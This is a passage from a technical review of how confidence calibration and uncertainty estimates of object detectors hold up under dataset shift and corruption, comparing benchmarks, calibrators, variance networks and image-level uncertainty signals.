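The detector's score drops if it rejects clean images from the new dataset or copies corrupted at severity 1 or 3, but not if it rejects copies corrupted at severity 5.

The benchmark combines calibration and accuracy in a single quality score, the harmonic mean of what is left after subtracting each error from 1:

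$$\text{IDQ} = \frac{2\,(1-\text{LaECE})(1-\text{LRP})}{(1-\text{LaECE})+(1-\text{LRP})}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the weaker of its two parts, so good calibration can't make up for poor accuracy.

Uncalibrated detectors varied widely in calibration error (LaECE) on the new datasets. On Obj45K, LaECE was 43.3% for Faster R-CNN (which was strongly overconfident), 32.0% for RS R-CNN, 15.9% for Deformable DETR and 15.7% for the one-stage detector ATSS. On BDD45K, it was 26.5% for Faster R-CNN and 16.8% for ATSS. In a separate test of uncalibrated Faster R-CNN on Obj45K, corrupting the images raised LaECE from 41.7% to 43.9%, a small increase compared with the error on uncorrupted images.

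The next table covers the full self-aware detectors, which have calibrated scores and can reject images. Oksuz and colleagues report only accuracy for the source data.

| Detector | Source LRP | New dataset: LaECE | New dataset: LRP | With corruption: LaECE | With corruption: LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *COCO to Obj45K* | | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.5 | 17.3 | 74.9 | 18.1 | 84.4 |
| RS R-CNN | 58.1 | 17.1 | 73.9 | 17.8 | 83.5 |
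| ATSS | 58.5 | 16.6 | 74.0 | 18.2 | 83.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 55.9 | 16.4 | 72.3 | 17.9 | 81.9 |
| *nuImages to BDD45K* | | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 54.3 | 9.5 | 73.1 | 7.2 | 83.0 |
| ATSS | 53.2 | 8.8 | 71.5 | 6.8 | 81.5 |

The change of dataset reduced the detectors' performance by about as large a share as the corruption that followed. With performance measured as 100 minus LRP, the six detectors lost 37% to 41% on clear images from the new dataset, then 35% to 38% of the remainder under corruption. The scores on the source dataset are slightly inflated because the thresholds were chosen to suit its images.

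In the driving version, corruption lowered both detectors' calibration error (LaECE) while their accuracy got worse. Faster R-CNN's fell from 9.5% to 7.2% as its LRP error rose from 73.1 to 83.0. The detectors were calibrated and allowed to reject the worst images at severity 5, so the fall is weak evidence of how corruption affects raw scores. Taylor and colleagues note that Faster R-CNN's errors on BDD45K were mostly missed objects, which LaECE doesn't count.

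The combined score for calibration and accuracy gives a better picture of the Faster R-CNN result. It fell from 41.5 on BDD45K to 28.8 with corruption, because accuracy dropped from 26.9% to 17.0%, although calibration rose from 90.5% to 92.8%.

Kuzucu and colleagues also tested their uncalibrated Deformable DETR on Obj45K, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of shift directly:

| Test images | LaECE0 | LaACE0 | LRP |
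|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | 12.7 | 27.1 | 57.3 |
| COCO-C | 14.6 | 28.7 | 71.5 |
| Obj45K | 16.4 | 35.8 | 72.0 |

Accuracy fell by almost the same amount under both shifts. But LaACE0, the average gap between each box's score and its IoU, rose by 8.7 points on Obj45K and by only 1.6 on COCO-C. LaECE0 also rose about twice as much on Obj45K. For this detector, new photographs weakened the link between score and box quality far more than blur, noise and artificial weather did.

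### Does a calibrator fitted on the source data still help?

The benchmark's calibrators are straight lines, one per class, that Oksuz and colleagues fitted to COCO or nuImages validation images by linear regression. On the new datasets, they had these effects on LaECE:

| Detector | Uncalibrated | With linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Obj45K | 43.3 | 17.7 |
| RS R-CNN, Obj45K | 32.0 | 17.4 |
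| ATSS, Obj45K | 15.7 | 16.8 |
| Deformable DETR, Obj45K | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD45K | 26.5 | 9.8 |
| ATSS, BDD45K | 16.8 | 9.0 |

The calibrators helped greatly where the raw scores were far off, but on Obj45K they did not help the two detectors whose error started near 16%. All four detectors finished with errors between 15.7% and 17.7%, which suggests that the remaining error comes less from the detector than from the difference between COCO and Objects365, the dataset from which Obj45K is drawn. A calibrator fitted on COCO contains no information about that difference.

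The tests by Kuzucu and colleagues reach the same level from another direction. With Obj45K added to the corruption and fog results, the LaECE0 of Deformable DETR was:

| Test images | Uncalibrated | Isotonic regression | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | 12.7 | 7.7 | −5.0 |
| COCO-C | 14.6 | 10.7 | −3.9 |
| Obj45K | 16.4 | 17.2 | +0.8 |
| Cityscapes, clean | 20.3 | 9.0 | −11.3 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 10.0 | −8.5 |
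| Cityscapes-C | 21.4 | 16.4 | −5.0 |

Calibration lowered the error in every test that altered the original images. It failed only on Obj45K, the one test with new photographs. Five methods that build calibration into training also gave no clear gain there. Their errors ranged from 16.3% to 18.8%, and Cal-DETR, the best of the five on clean COCO, had the highest.

Isotonic regression looks slightly better on LaACE0, which it lowered on Obj45K from 35.8% to 33.3%. The two measures can disagree because LaECE0 compares average scores with average IoU, while LaACE0 compares each box's score with its own IoU. Suppose 60 of 100 boxes have an IoU of 0.8 and the other 40 match no object, so the average IoU is 0.48. If every box has a score of 0.48, LaECE0 is zero and LaACE0 is 0.384. Raising every score to 0.6 worsens LaECE0 to 0.12 but improves LaACE0 to 0.36, because most boxes' scores are now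 closer to their own IoU. The first set of scores is better for a system that treats scores as average quality.

Transferring a calibrator in the opposite direction doesn't work either. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on Objects365 images and applied it to the COCO test images. D-ECE was 14.2%, worse than the uncalibrated detector's 12.8%. When they fitted the same method on COCO images, D-ECE was 1.3%. The detector, test images and AP were the same in both cases, so the 12.9-point gap came entirely from the images used for fitting.

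This casts doubt on many published comparisons. According to Kuzucu and colleagues, papers on calibration losses usually fit the calibrator they compare against on a different dataset from the detector's training data, which puts it at a disadvantage. They use Objects365 for models trained on COCO and BDD100K for models trained on Cityscapes. Choosing the operating threshold on these shifted images also makes the detector less accurate. In the tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, it raised LRP error from 57.3 to 61.5 on COCO and from 57.2 to 60.3 on Cityscapes.

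The rival method is usually temperature scaling, which has a single fitted number $T$:

$$\hat p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\bigl(\sigma^{-1}(\hat p)/T\bigr)$$

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged whatever the value of $T$, so it can't correct a detector whose boxes with that score are right 70% of the time. In the 2022 paper by Munir and colleagues, it raised FCOS's D-ECE by 7 to 10 points on Cityscapes, KITTI and Sim10K, and by about as much after each move to another dataset. It lowered Faster R-CNN's D-ECE from 16.3% to 13.7% on BDD100K and from 13.9% to 11.9% on the move from Sim10K to Cityscapes. Since FCOS got worse on its own source data too, the dataset shift can't be the only cause.

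The calibrator's design accounts for part of the problem. On clean Cityscapes, Kuzucu and colleagues found that plain temperature scaling left LaECE0 at 20.9% even when they fitted it on Cityscapes images. Fitting a separate temperature for each class, on boxes above a threshold, reduced the error to 12.7%. Platt scaling, which adds a shift term, lowered it to 9.6%.

A calibrator could also adjust its correction to how unfamiliar an image is. Roschewitz and colleagues describe density-aware calibration, which measures how far an input is from its nearest neighbours in the network's internal features and changes the temperature accordingly. *Query2Uncertainty* applies this to 3D detectors on nuScenes, a driving dataset with ten object classes, where the density-aware calibrators gave better class scores than the ordinary versions in almost all cases. Roschewitz and colleagues caution that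 such methods need more tests on real shifts, because much of the evidence in image classification comes from synthetic corruptions. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* instead uses a calibrator that also estimates how uncertain its correction is. A large uncertainty could indicate that the calibrator has little relevant data for a box.

### How much of the change comes from geography?

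Geographic distance poorly predicts how much AP a detector loses. FCOS kept only 40% of its AP@0.5 between KITTI and Cityscapes, which both show German roads, and 43% between Cityscapes and BDD100K, which were recorded on different continents. D-ECE fell in the move within Germany and rose in the move to America, but those tests also differed in classes, cameras and image difficulty, so the change in calibration can't be attributed to location.

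An earlier accuracy study, *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), did find a geographic effect. It tested 3D detectors, which estimate an object's size and position in metres, and identified regional differences in car size as the main cause of lost accuracy. A simple correction for average car size recovered much of the loss. This explanation doesn't apply directly to the detectors discussed here, which draw boxes in pixels. A car's size in an image depends more on its distance and the lens than on whether it is a hatchback or a pickup truck.

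However, detection accuracy depends heavily on an object's size in pixels. In the 2022 tests on BDD100K, FCOS scored an AP of 20.0 on large objects and 3.5 on small ones (under 32 pixels). *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) reports that confidence scores are also miscalibrated by different amounts for boxes of different sizes, and that this bias lowers accuracy.

A different mix of object sizes could change the calibration error even if the detector behaved the same on each size. Suppose it gives every box a score of 0.7, and 80% of its large boxes and 40% of its small ones are correct. If 80% of the boxes are large, overall precision is 0.72 and D-ECE is 0.02. On a dataset where only 40% are large, precision is 0.56 and D-ECE is 0.14. Munir and colleagues say their 2022 study leaves open how object size affects calibration.

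A new camera can have the same effect by changing where objects appear in the image. A wider or narrower lens moves pedestrians and parked cars towards or away from the edge, where Küppers and colleagues found larger calibration errors. Datasets also differ in the number of objects per image. Obj45K has about 5.3 labelled objects per image compared with COCO's 7.3, and fewer real objects tend to lower precision at a given score.

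Differences in class definitions and labelling rules between datasets are the easiest to mistake for a fault in the detector. Oksuz and colleagues removed some of these by matching classes and merging riders with their bicycles, so those don't explain the large losses on BDD45K. Matching classes doesn't correct for how tightly each dataset's annotators draw boxes. One way to measure the effect of the remaining differences would be to relabel a few hundred target images by the source dataset's rules and calculate the calibration error under both sets of labels.

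No calibration test described here changes only the location. Cityscapes comes closest, because its training and validation images come from different cities but share the same type of camera and labelling rules. Every result on its clean validation images therefore tests the detector in new cities. But the papers give no comparable results for unseen images from the training cities, so the effect of changing cities on calibration is unknown. Calibrators were tested under easier conditions. Kuzucu and colleagues split the validation set at random, so the images used to fit each calibrator came from the same cities as those used to test it.

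A cleaner experiment would use one camera rig and one labelling team in several cities, leave each city out of training in turn, and compare calibration error in the left-out city with calibration error on unseen images from the training cities. To help locate the fault, Deshmukh and colleagues propose separately measuring what share of real objects gets a candidate region, how often the detector names the class correctly when given the true boxes, how far its correct boxes are from the true ones, and how well its confidence matches its results. If only the box positions got worse in the new city, different labelling habits would be a likely cause. A fall in the share of objects with a candidate region would mean the detector is overlooking unfamiliar objects.

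## Do other uncertainty estimates hold up?

Detectors can provide uncertainty estimates besides the confidence score. Some predict how far each box may be from its true position. Researchers can also run several detectors, or one detector several times, and measure how much the boxes differ. Or they can combine the scores in an image into one value for the whole scene.

In the one benchmark that tested both, simulated bad weather and blur affected predicted position errors less than confidence scores. A change of city may affect the predicted position errors more than weather and blur do. Uncertainty estimates for the whole image tend to rise as images get worse, but most of them miss mild damage and track accuracy poorly on a new dataset.

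### How far off a box may be

An ordinary detector predicts one number for each coordinate of a box. A variance network adds a second number, so each coordinate becomes a bell curve centred on the predicted position $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$. A large $\sigma$ means the true edge could be many pixels from the predicted one.

The detector learns $\sigma$ from a scoring rule, a formula that penalises a curve according to where the true position $z$ turns out to be. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, compared the usual rule, negative log-likelihood, with the energy score. For one coordinate, leaving out a constant, these are

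$$\text{NLL} = \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma, \qquad \text{ES} = \mathbb{E}|X-z| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent random draws from the curve. The first term of the energy score is the average distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread. If a box edge is 2 pixels off, the penalties are:

| Predicted σ (pixels) | Negative log-likelihood | Energy score |
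|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (far too narrow) | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 (about right) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 (far too wide) | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Log-likelihood penalises a narrow curve much more than a wide one, so training with it favours wide curves. Harakeh and Waslander found that this training can produce wide curves whether or not the box is accurate. They tested detectors on COCO, corrupted COCO and Open Images, and concluded that training with the energy score gives narrower and better-calibrated curves.

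*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* reports a later test of nine detectors of this kind on corrupted COCO images. Training with log-likelihood often gave very wide curves, while a third rule, which trains the variance to equal the squared error, tended to give overconfident ones. The energy score gave the most balanced results of the three.

### Box position in simulated snow, glare and darkness

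*Query2Uncertainty* tests the energy score and a loss equivalent to log-likelihood on PETR, a detector that uses images from six cameras to predict 3D boxes for the objects around a vehicle. The test images are nuScenes driving scenes with simulated corruptions at three severities.

The measure is the miscalibration area. Predicted curves give a range for each position at any chosen probability, and a 90% range should contain the true position 90% of the time. The area adds up the gaps over all probabilities:

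$$\text{MCA} = \int_0^1 \bigl|\hat\pi(p) - p\bigr|\,dp$$

Here $\hat\pi(p)$ is the share of true positions that fall inside the range for probability $p$. Zero is perfect, and 50% is the worst possible value. In per cent, PETR's results with the log-likelihood loss were:

| Images | Centre | Size | Heading | Centre, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.4 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
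| Darkness | 4.2 | 5.6 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| Fog | 4.7 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Motion blur | 5.1 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 3.6 |
| Brightness | 5.6 | 6.3 | 11.6 | 4.8 |
| Snow | 6.0 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

The error for the box centre rose by 16% on average, from 4.4% to 5.1%, while the D-ECE of the same detector's confidence scores rose by 52%, from 8.6% to 13.0%. If every range were too narrow by the same factor, an area of 4.4% would mean that $\sigma$ was about 13% too small, and an area of 6.0% would mean it was about 17% too small. So even in snow, the predicted position errors changed only moderately.

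However, the position test leaves out the worst boxes, because it covers only those whose centre lies within 2 metres of a real object's centre. If snow pushes a box from 1.5 to 2.5 metres off, it counts as a false alarm and drops out of the calculation. The study gives no accuracy figures for the corrupted images, so it is unknown how many boxes dropped out.

Temperature scaling, fitted separately for each class on clean images, kept the calibration error for box centres below the raw detector's under every corruption. But corruption still raised the error after scaling from 1.7% to 3.8% on average. Confidence calibrators still helped on corrupted Cityscapes images, but much less than on clean ones.

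A simpler calibrator, which sets the uncertainty from the object's distance alone and does not use PETR's own variance, beat the raw detector on clean images but did worse under corruption. Its centre error was 2.4% on clean images and 7.4% under corruption, where the raw detector's was 5.1%. A rule based only on distance cannot widen the uncertainty range when the image is poor.

The energy score didn't show the advantage that Harakeh and Waslander found. With PETR, its centre error was 6.9% on clean images and 8.2% under corruption, both worse than log-likelihood. With a lidar-based detector, the energy score had a lower error than log-likelihood on clean images (3.4% against 4.7%), but only slightly lower under corruption (6.1% against 6.4%). The best training rule seems to depend on the detector, and better results on clean images are weak evidence of better results under shift.

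### Box position in another city

*Query2Uncertainty* also trains and calibrates PETR on the Boston scenes of nuScenes and tests it on the Singapore scenes. The sensors and labelling rules stay the same, as they do between Cityscapes cities, but traffic in Singapore drives on the other side of the road.

In Singapore, the uncalibrated centre error was 10.1%, more than twice the 4.4% for the detector trained on both cities and well above any corruption result. By the same rough conversion as before, $\sigma$ would be about 28% too small. Temperature scaling reduced the error only to 8.6%.

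The study's explanation for its regression results, that geometric features change relatively little between locations, is hard to reconcile with an error this large. Some of the difference may come from training on fewer scenes, and the effect of the city can't be isolated without a result on unseen Boston scenes.

### Spread over repeated runs

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the same detector, each trained from different random starting weights, and the spread of their boxes is the uncertainty estimate. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread with less computation by running one detector several times with random parts of the network switched off.

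In tests of image classifiers by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles were among the methods that held up best under shift. This approach is harder to apply to detectors because each run returns a different set of boxes, and software has to decide which boxes describe the same object before it can measure their spread.

The clustering step failed in *Query2Uncertainty*, even on clean images. With six runs each, the centre error was 28.9% for the ensemble and 35.9% for dropout, compared with 4.4% for the single detector's own variance. Errors that large correspond to a spread roughly a third of the correct size for the ensemble and a quarter for dropout. In crowded scenes, clustering often merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. Using twelve runs instead of six didn't help.

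The study didn't test either method under corruption, so it remains unclear how this kind of spread behaves for 3D detectors in bad weather. The dropout runs that Munir and colleagues used for self-training helped to choose better-calibrated boxes, but that doesn't show whether the size of the spread is correct.

### One value for a whole image

In the benchmark by Oksuz and colleagues, the average uncertainty of an image's three most confident boxes rose as corruption became more severe, while AP fell. This average also separated images that contain a known object from images that contain none, with an AUROC of about 94%. AUROC here is the chance that a random image without a known object gets a higher uncertainty than a random image with one, and guessing would give 50%.

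For the images most similar to the training data, the AUROC was only about 84%, so about one pair in six was ranked in the wrong order. Those are the images a vehicle would most easily confuse with normal scenes.

Recognising a corrupted image is even harder. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* applies the same three-box method to the variance networks described above and measures how well each signal separates clean COCO images from corrupted ones. The signals include the sum of the box variances, the joint volume of the curves, and BRISQUE, a 2012 image-quality score that doesn't use a detector.

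| Signal | Detector | AUROC at severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | RetinaNet, log-likelihood | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| Sum of box variances | RetinaNet, energy score | 52.6 | 57.1 | 65.4 |
| Volume of box curves | DETR, energy score | 45.8 | 34.0 | 31.5 |
| BRISQUE | None | 74.7 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| Degradation manifold | YOLOv10 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |

The confidence signal is barely better than guessing at the mildest severity. With an alarm threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, it misses 90% of corrupted images at severity 1 and 53% at severity 5. A detector's uncertainty can therefore rise on average, as Oksuz and colleagues found, while most corrupted images still raise no alarm. The signal probably misses them because a blurred street often still contains a few large, close cars, which can supply all three detections in the average.

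At severity 5, DETR's curve volume gave the corrupted image the smaller predicted position error in about two pairs out of three. A system that relied on this signal would become more certain as the image got worse. The sum of the variances from the same detector rose slightly, with an AUROC of 56.1% at severity 5, so the way the variances are combined can determine whether estimated uncertainty rises or falls with corruption.

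### Predicting accuracy image by image

An alarm for corrupted images doesn't measure how well the detector is doing on a given image. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) addresses that question for DETR-type detectors. These detectors output hundreds of boxes per image. Training matches one box to each object and treats the rest as background, so one box per object gets a meaningful score and the scores of the others fall towards zero.

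When it is unclear which box will match the object, the surplus boxes keep higher scores. Park and colleagues derive the score that minimises the training loss for a box with a probability $P$ of being matched:

$$p = \frac{P}{P + w\,(1-P)}$$

The weight $w$, typically 0.1, reduces the penalty for mistakes on background boxes. A box with a 1% chance of a match gets a score of about 0.09, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.53. Even a small chance of a match therefore produces a noticeable score in boxes that a system would normally discard. A box with a 50% chance gets 0.91, which may have contributed to DETR's overconfidence on real photographs in the tests by Mahin and colleagues.

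Park and colleagues' value for an image is the average score of the kept boxes minus a multiple of the average score of the discarded ones. They checked it against the AP of each single image, using four detectors trained on COCO. The table gives the range of correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none:

| Test images | Average score of kept boxes | Kept minus discarded | Kept minus discarded, with boxes chosen from the true labels |
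|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.48–0.55 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Cityscapes | 0.25–0.39 | 0.36–0.44 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 0.19–0.28 | 0.28–0.35 | 0.61–0.67 |

Using the discarded boxes helps on all three datasets, but the correlation with per-image AP still falls by about half between COCO and Foggy Cityscapes. The share of the variation in AP that the estimate accounts for (the squared correlation) drops from 35–43% to 8–12%. Most of the loss comes with the move from COCO to clear Cityscapes images, and less comes with fog. This matches the confidence results, where new photographs did more harm than simulated changes to old ones.

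The last column shows that the method fails at box selection. When the kept boxes are the ones that match objects, the correlation in fog is as high as on COCO. The scores are still informative, but a threshold chosen on COCO no longer picks out the right boxes. It discards a low-scoring box on a real pedestrian, for example, so the average over the kept boxes leaves out the detector's uncertainty about that pedestrian. A deployed system doesn't have the true labels, so the column is an upper limit, but it suggests that better box selection could recover much of the loss.

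### Measuring the image instead of the detector's output

A degradation manifold avoids the boxes altogether. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* adds a small network to the detector's internal features and trains it to place images with the same kind of damage close together. The uncertainty value is an image's distance from the average position of clean images:

$$S(x) = 1 - z(x)\cdot\mu_{\text{clean}}$$

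Here $z(x)$ is the image's position and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average position of clean images, both as vectors of length 1. With YOLOv10 and an alarm threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, this value misses 26% of corrupted images at severity 1 and 9% at severity 5.

Part of the advantage comes from training on artificially corrupted images. An ordinary classifier trained to tell clean from corrupted images, using the same features and the same training corruptions, reached 85.4% at severity 1 and 90.2% at severity 5. The test corruptions differed from those in training, but software generated both.

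Real weather was harder. On three driving datasets with heavy snow, heavy rain or dense fog, the AUROC ranged from 64% to 97%, and it improved when the image damage used in training included simulated weather. In light snow, adding simulated weather raised the AUROC from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 81%. On COCO, the AUROC also stayed near 50% for the first four severities of gradual darkening, then jumped to 98% at the fifth.

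The method is also designed to ignore changes in location. Clean images from several datasets lie close together in the feature space, so it does not raise an alarm in every new city. But confidence scores can become miscalibrated on a new dataset even when the images are sharp, and the method would not detect this.

### Good rankings with wrong values

An uncertainty estimate can rank boxes or images correctly and still be too large or too small. If a detector halved every $\sigma$, the order of the boxes would not change, but the ranges would contain the true position far less often than they should. AUROC doesn't measure this kind of error because it depends only on order, and the correlations used by Park and colleagues would not change if every image's value were 0.2 too high.

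The degradation manifold separated clean images from those with Gaussian noise almost perfectly at every severity, with an AUROC of 99.9%. But the average distance from the clean images tended to shrink as the noise got stronger, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between severity and distance. The distance is therefore a reliable sign that noise is present but a misleading measure of how strong it is. It increased steadily with severity for only 5 of the 19 corruption types tested.

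Its relation to accuracy has the same limit. Across 120 combinations of damage type and severity, those that were easier to tell from clean images generally lowered YOLOv10's mAP more, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, was 0.41. Accuracy loss can keep growing after the AUROC reaches its maximum of 100%.

How much this matters depends on the use. A system that slows down when an image looks abnormal needs a good ranking and one threshold, and engineers would have to set that threshold again after changing cameras. A tracker needs an accurate $\sigma$, because it typically weights each measured position by $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is 28% too small, as the rough conversion suggests for PETR in Singapore, the tracker gives each position measured from the camera nearly twice the weight it should, even if the detector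 ranks its boxes perfectly.

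## Why does calibration error sometimes fall while accuracy falls?

Calibration error fell or barely moved in many of these tests, although accuracy fell in nearly all of them. For uncalibrated detectors, the main cases are:

- Faster R-CNN in simulated fog, whose D-ECE roughly halved
- Deformable DETR and DINO on Cor-COCO, whose D-ECE fell by about two points
- FCOS and Faster R-CNN after a move from Sim10K to Cityscapes, whose D-ECE fell by 4 and 10 points
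- Faster R-CNN after a move from Cityscapes to BDD100K, whose D-ECE stayed the same
- three YOLO models in real bad weather, whose D-ECE was close to zero on clear days and shrank a little further

In each case where the error fell, scores and precision moved closer together. Researchers have tested some of the possible reasons more thoroughly than others:

| Possible reason | How far researchers have tested it |
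|---|---|
| The share of candidate boxes on real objects changed | Not in isolation; the argument is arithmetic |
| The detector missed objects, which D-ECE leaves out | One experiment, with noise and blur |
| The evaluator counted a different set of boxes | On clean images only |
| The detector was poorly trained to begin with | On clean images only |
| The labels leave out real objects | For accuracy, but not for D-ECE under shift |

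Several of these could be at work in the same test.

### The share of candidates that are real

Before a detector returns anything, it scores many candidate boxes in each image. Some cover a real object and the rest cover background. Let $p$ be the share that cover a real object. Let $f_1$ be the share of those boxes that get a particular score, and $f_0$ the share of the background boxes that get the same score. Out of $N$ candidates, $pNf_1$ boxes with that score are correct and $(1-p)Nf_0$ are false alarms, so

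$$\text{precision} = \frac{pNf_1}{pNf_1 + (1-p)Nf_0} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + 1 - p}, \qquad r = \frac{f_1}{f_0}$$

The likelihood ratio $r$ is how many times more often real objects get this score than background does. Three examples show how precision depends on both numbers:

| Share of real candidates, $p$ | Likelihood ratio, $r$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |

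Precision drops by 30 points from the first row to the second because fewer candidates are real objects, even though the score is equally strong evidence of an object in both rows. In the third row, real objects are as common as in the first, but the score is weaker evidence, which could happen if fog made patches of background look more like cars.

Suppose these boxes all have a score of 0.65. At $p = 0.5$ and $r = 4$, their precision is 0.8, so the detector is underconfident by 0.15. If the scenes become emptier and $p$ falls to about 0.32, precision falls to 0.65 and the calibration error disappears. At $p = 0.2$, precision is 0.5, so the detector is overconfident by 0.15 and its D-ECE is the same as at $p = 0.5$. An evaluator who tested the shifted detector only at $p \approx 0.32$ would report that the shift had fixed its calibration.

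The share can also rise. Thick fog hides distant clutter that a detector might mistake for a car. If $p$ rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the calibration error of a detector that gave these boxes a score of 0.8 would fall from 0.3 to zero. This may partly explain Faster R-CNN's results in simulated fog, but that is a guess.

The real photographs tested by Mahin and colleagues allow a rough check. Their clear images held 11.1 cars each, their foggy ones 4.4 and their night ones 4.1. Assume that Faster R-CNN considers about the same number of background patches in every image. The odds that a candidate is real then scale with the number of cars, and the formula predicts what emptier roads alone would do to the precision on cars:

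| Test images | Cars per image | Precision predicted from emptier roads alone | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 11.1 | – | 0.48 |
| Fog | 4.4 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Night | 4.1 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

On this estimate, emptier roads explain most of the drop at night, and darkness explains the rest. In fog, precision was higher than predicted, so the cars must have been easier to tell from the background than those in the clear images. The assumption is crude, because Swiss and American streets have different backgrounds. Still, a change in traffic density alone could apparently move precision by 20 points.

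The same arithmetic affects calibrators, because a calibrator fitted on COCO has COCO's share of real candidates built into it. Obj45K has about a quarter fewer labelled objects per image, so a score that corresponded to a precision of 0.70 on COCO would correspond to about 0.63 there, if nothing else differed. Correcting for a change in $p$ alone requires adding the same constant to the log-odds of every score. Platt scaling has a term for this constant, unlike temperature scaling, but the correction requires knowing the new share with either method.

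An evaluator could test this directly with an existing detector by adding photographs of empty roads to a test set in steps and recomputing the precision at each confidence score.

### Objects that drop out of the calculation

Suppose a set of street scenes contains 100 objects, and a detector returns 100 boxes on a clear day, half with a score of 0.9 and half with a score of 0.6. Fog then lowers the scores of the second group below the operating threshold, so the detector discards those boxes.

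| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes scored 0.9 | 50, of which 45 correct | 50, of which 45 correct |
| Boxes scored 0.6 | 50, of which 20 correct | None |
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| D-ECE | 0.10 | 0 |
| Objects missed | 35 | 55 |

On the clear day, the first group's scores match its precision. The second group's precision is 0.4, which differs from its score by 0.2. That group makes up half of the boxes, so D-ECE is 0.10. In fog only the first group remains, so D-ECE falls to zero, although the detector now misses more than half of the objects.

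Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, came closest to testing this. They ran the small version of YOLOv5, a fast one-stage detector, on COCO and PASCAL VOC images with Gaussian noise and blur at five increasing intensities. D-ECE rose slightly at the mild intensities, then fell as the corruption got stronger. Three measures they proposed, which count missed objects, rose throughout and almost doubled on PASCAL VOC.

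The simplest of the three is the quadratic global calibration score:

$$\text{QGC} = \sum_{\text{correct}} (1-s)^2 + \sum_{\text{false}} s^2 + N_{FN}$$

Here $s$ is a box's score and $N_{FN}$ is the number of missed objects, each of which adds 1. In the fog example, QGC rises from 53.5 to 59.5 while D-ECE falls to zero.

The experiment confirms that the two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions under a shift, but it is weaker evidence about the scores themselves. Missed objects account for 35 of the 53.5 points in the example, and for 55 of the 59.5. QGC will therefore rise for almost any detector that loses many objects, however good its remaining scores are, so it partly measures accuracy. Conde and colleagues found that all three measures improved along with mAP across five sizes of YOLOv5, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

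The fall in D-ECE may also depend on how it was calculated. Conde and colleagues define D-ECE as a total over all boxes, without dividing by the number of boxes, but use an average in some experiments. They don't specify which version they used in the shift experiment. A total would fall simply because the detector returned fewer boxes from blurred images.

Their third measure, the expected global calibration error, treats each missed object as a false alarm with a score of 1 and adds it to the top bin. But in the printed formula, that bin's weight counts only the returned boxes. With their 15 bins, a detector that never scored a box above 0.93 would not be penalized for its misses.

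The same study's comparison of two remedies is more convincing. Histogram binning replaces each score with the precision measured for its bin on a separate set of images. Test-time augmentation runs the detector on flipped and resized copies of an image and combines the boxes. On clean PASCAL VOC images, binning lowered only D-ECE, while augmentation lowered only the three measures that include misses. This makes sense because binning can't add a box the detector never returned, whereas enlarging the image may let the detector find an object it had missed. On the most heavily shifted images, binning improved none of the measures and augmentation improved all of them, though it improved D-ECE only a little.

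Park and colleagues propose another way to account for missed objects. Their measure, OCE, calculates calibration per real object instead of per returned box, so it also reflects how well the detector's post-processing selects boxes.

Corrupted images allow a more precise test. A researcher could match the boxes from the clean and corrupted copies of an image by overlap and compute D-ECE only on boxes that appear in both. If D-ECE still fell, missed objects could not fully explain the drop.

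### Which boxes the evaluator counts

Oksuz and colleagues showed that an evaluator can lower the calibration error without changing the detector. When ATSS or Faster R-CNN returned fewer than a set number of boxes for a COCO image (100, 300 or 500), they filled the list up to that number with dummy boxes. Each dummy had a random class, a score of 0 and a size of one pixel, so it couldn't match any object. LaECE fell as the number of dummies grew, while AP did not change and LRP got worse.

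The size of the effect on D-ECE follows from the formula. In any bin, the number of boxes times the gap equals the difference between the number of correct boxes and the sum of the scores. A false box with a score of 0 changes neither, and only increases the total that D-ECE divides by. Adding $m$ dummies to $n$ boxes therefore gives

$$\text{D-ECE}_{\text{new}} = \text{D-ECE}\times\frac{n}{n+m}$$

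If a detector outputs 10 boxes per image with a calibration error of 15%, padding its list to 100 boxes would reduce the error to 1.5%, and padding it to 500 would reduce it to 0.3%.

Extra false boxes lower calibration error only if their scores are close to zero. Conde and colleagues added false boxes with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 to YOLOv5's results, and D-ECE rose slightly. They drop boxes scored below 0.1 before computing D-ECE, so the added boxes that counted probably had an average score of about 0.15 but a precision of zero.

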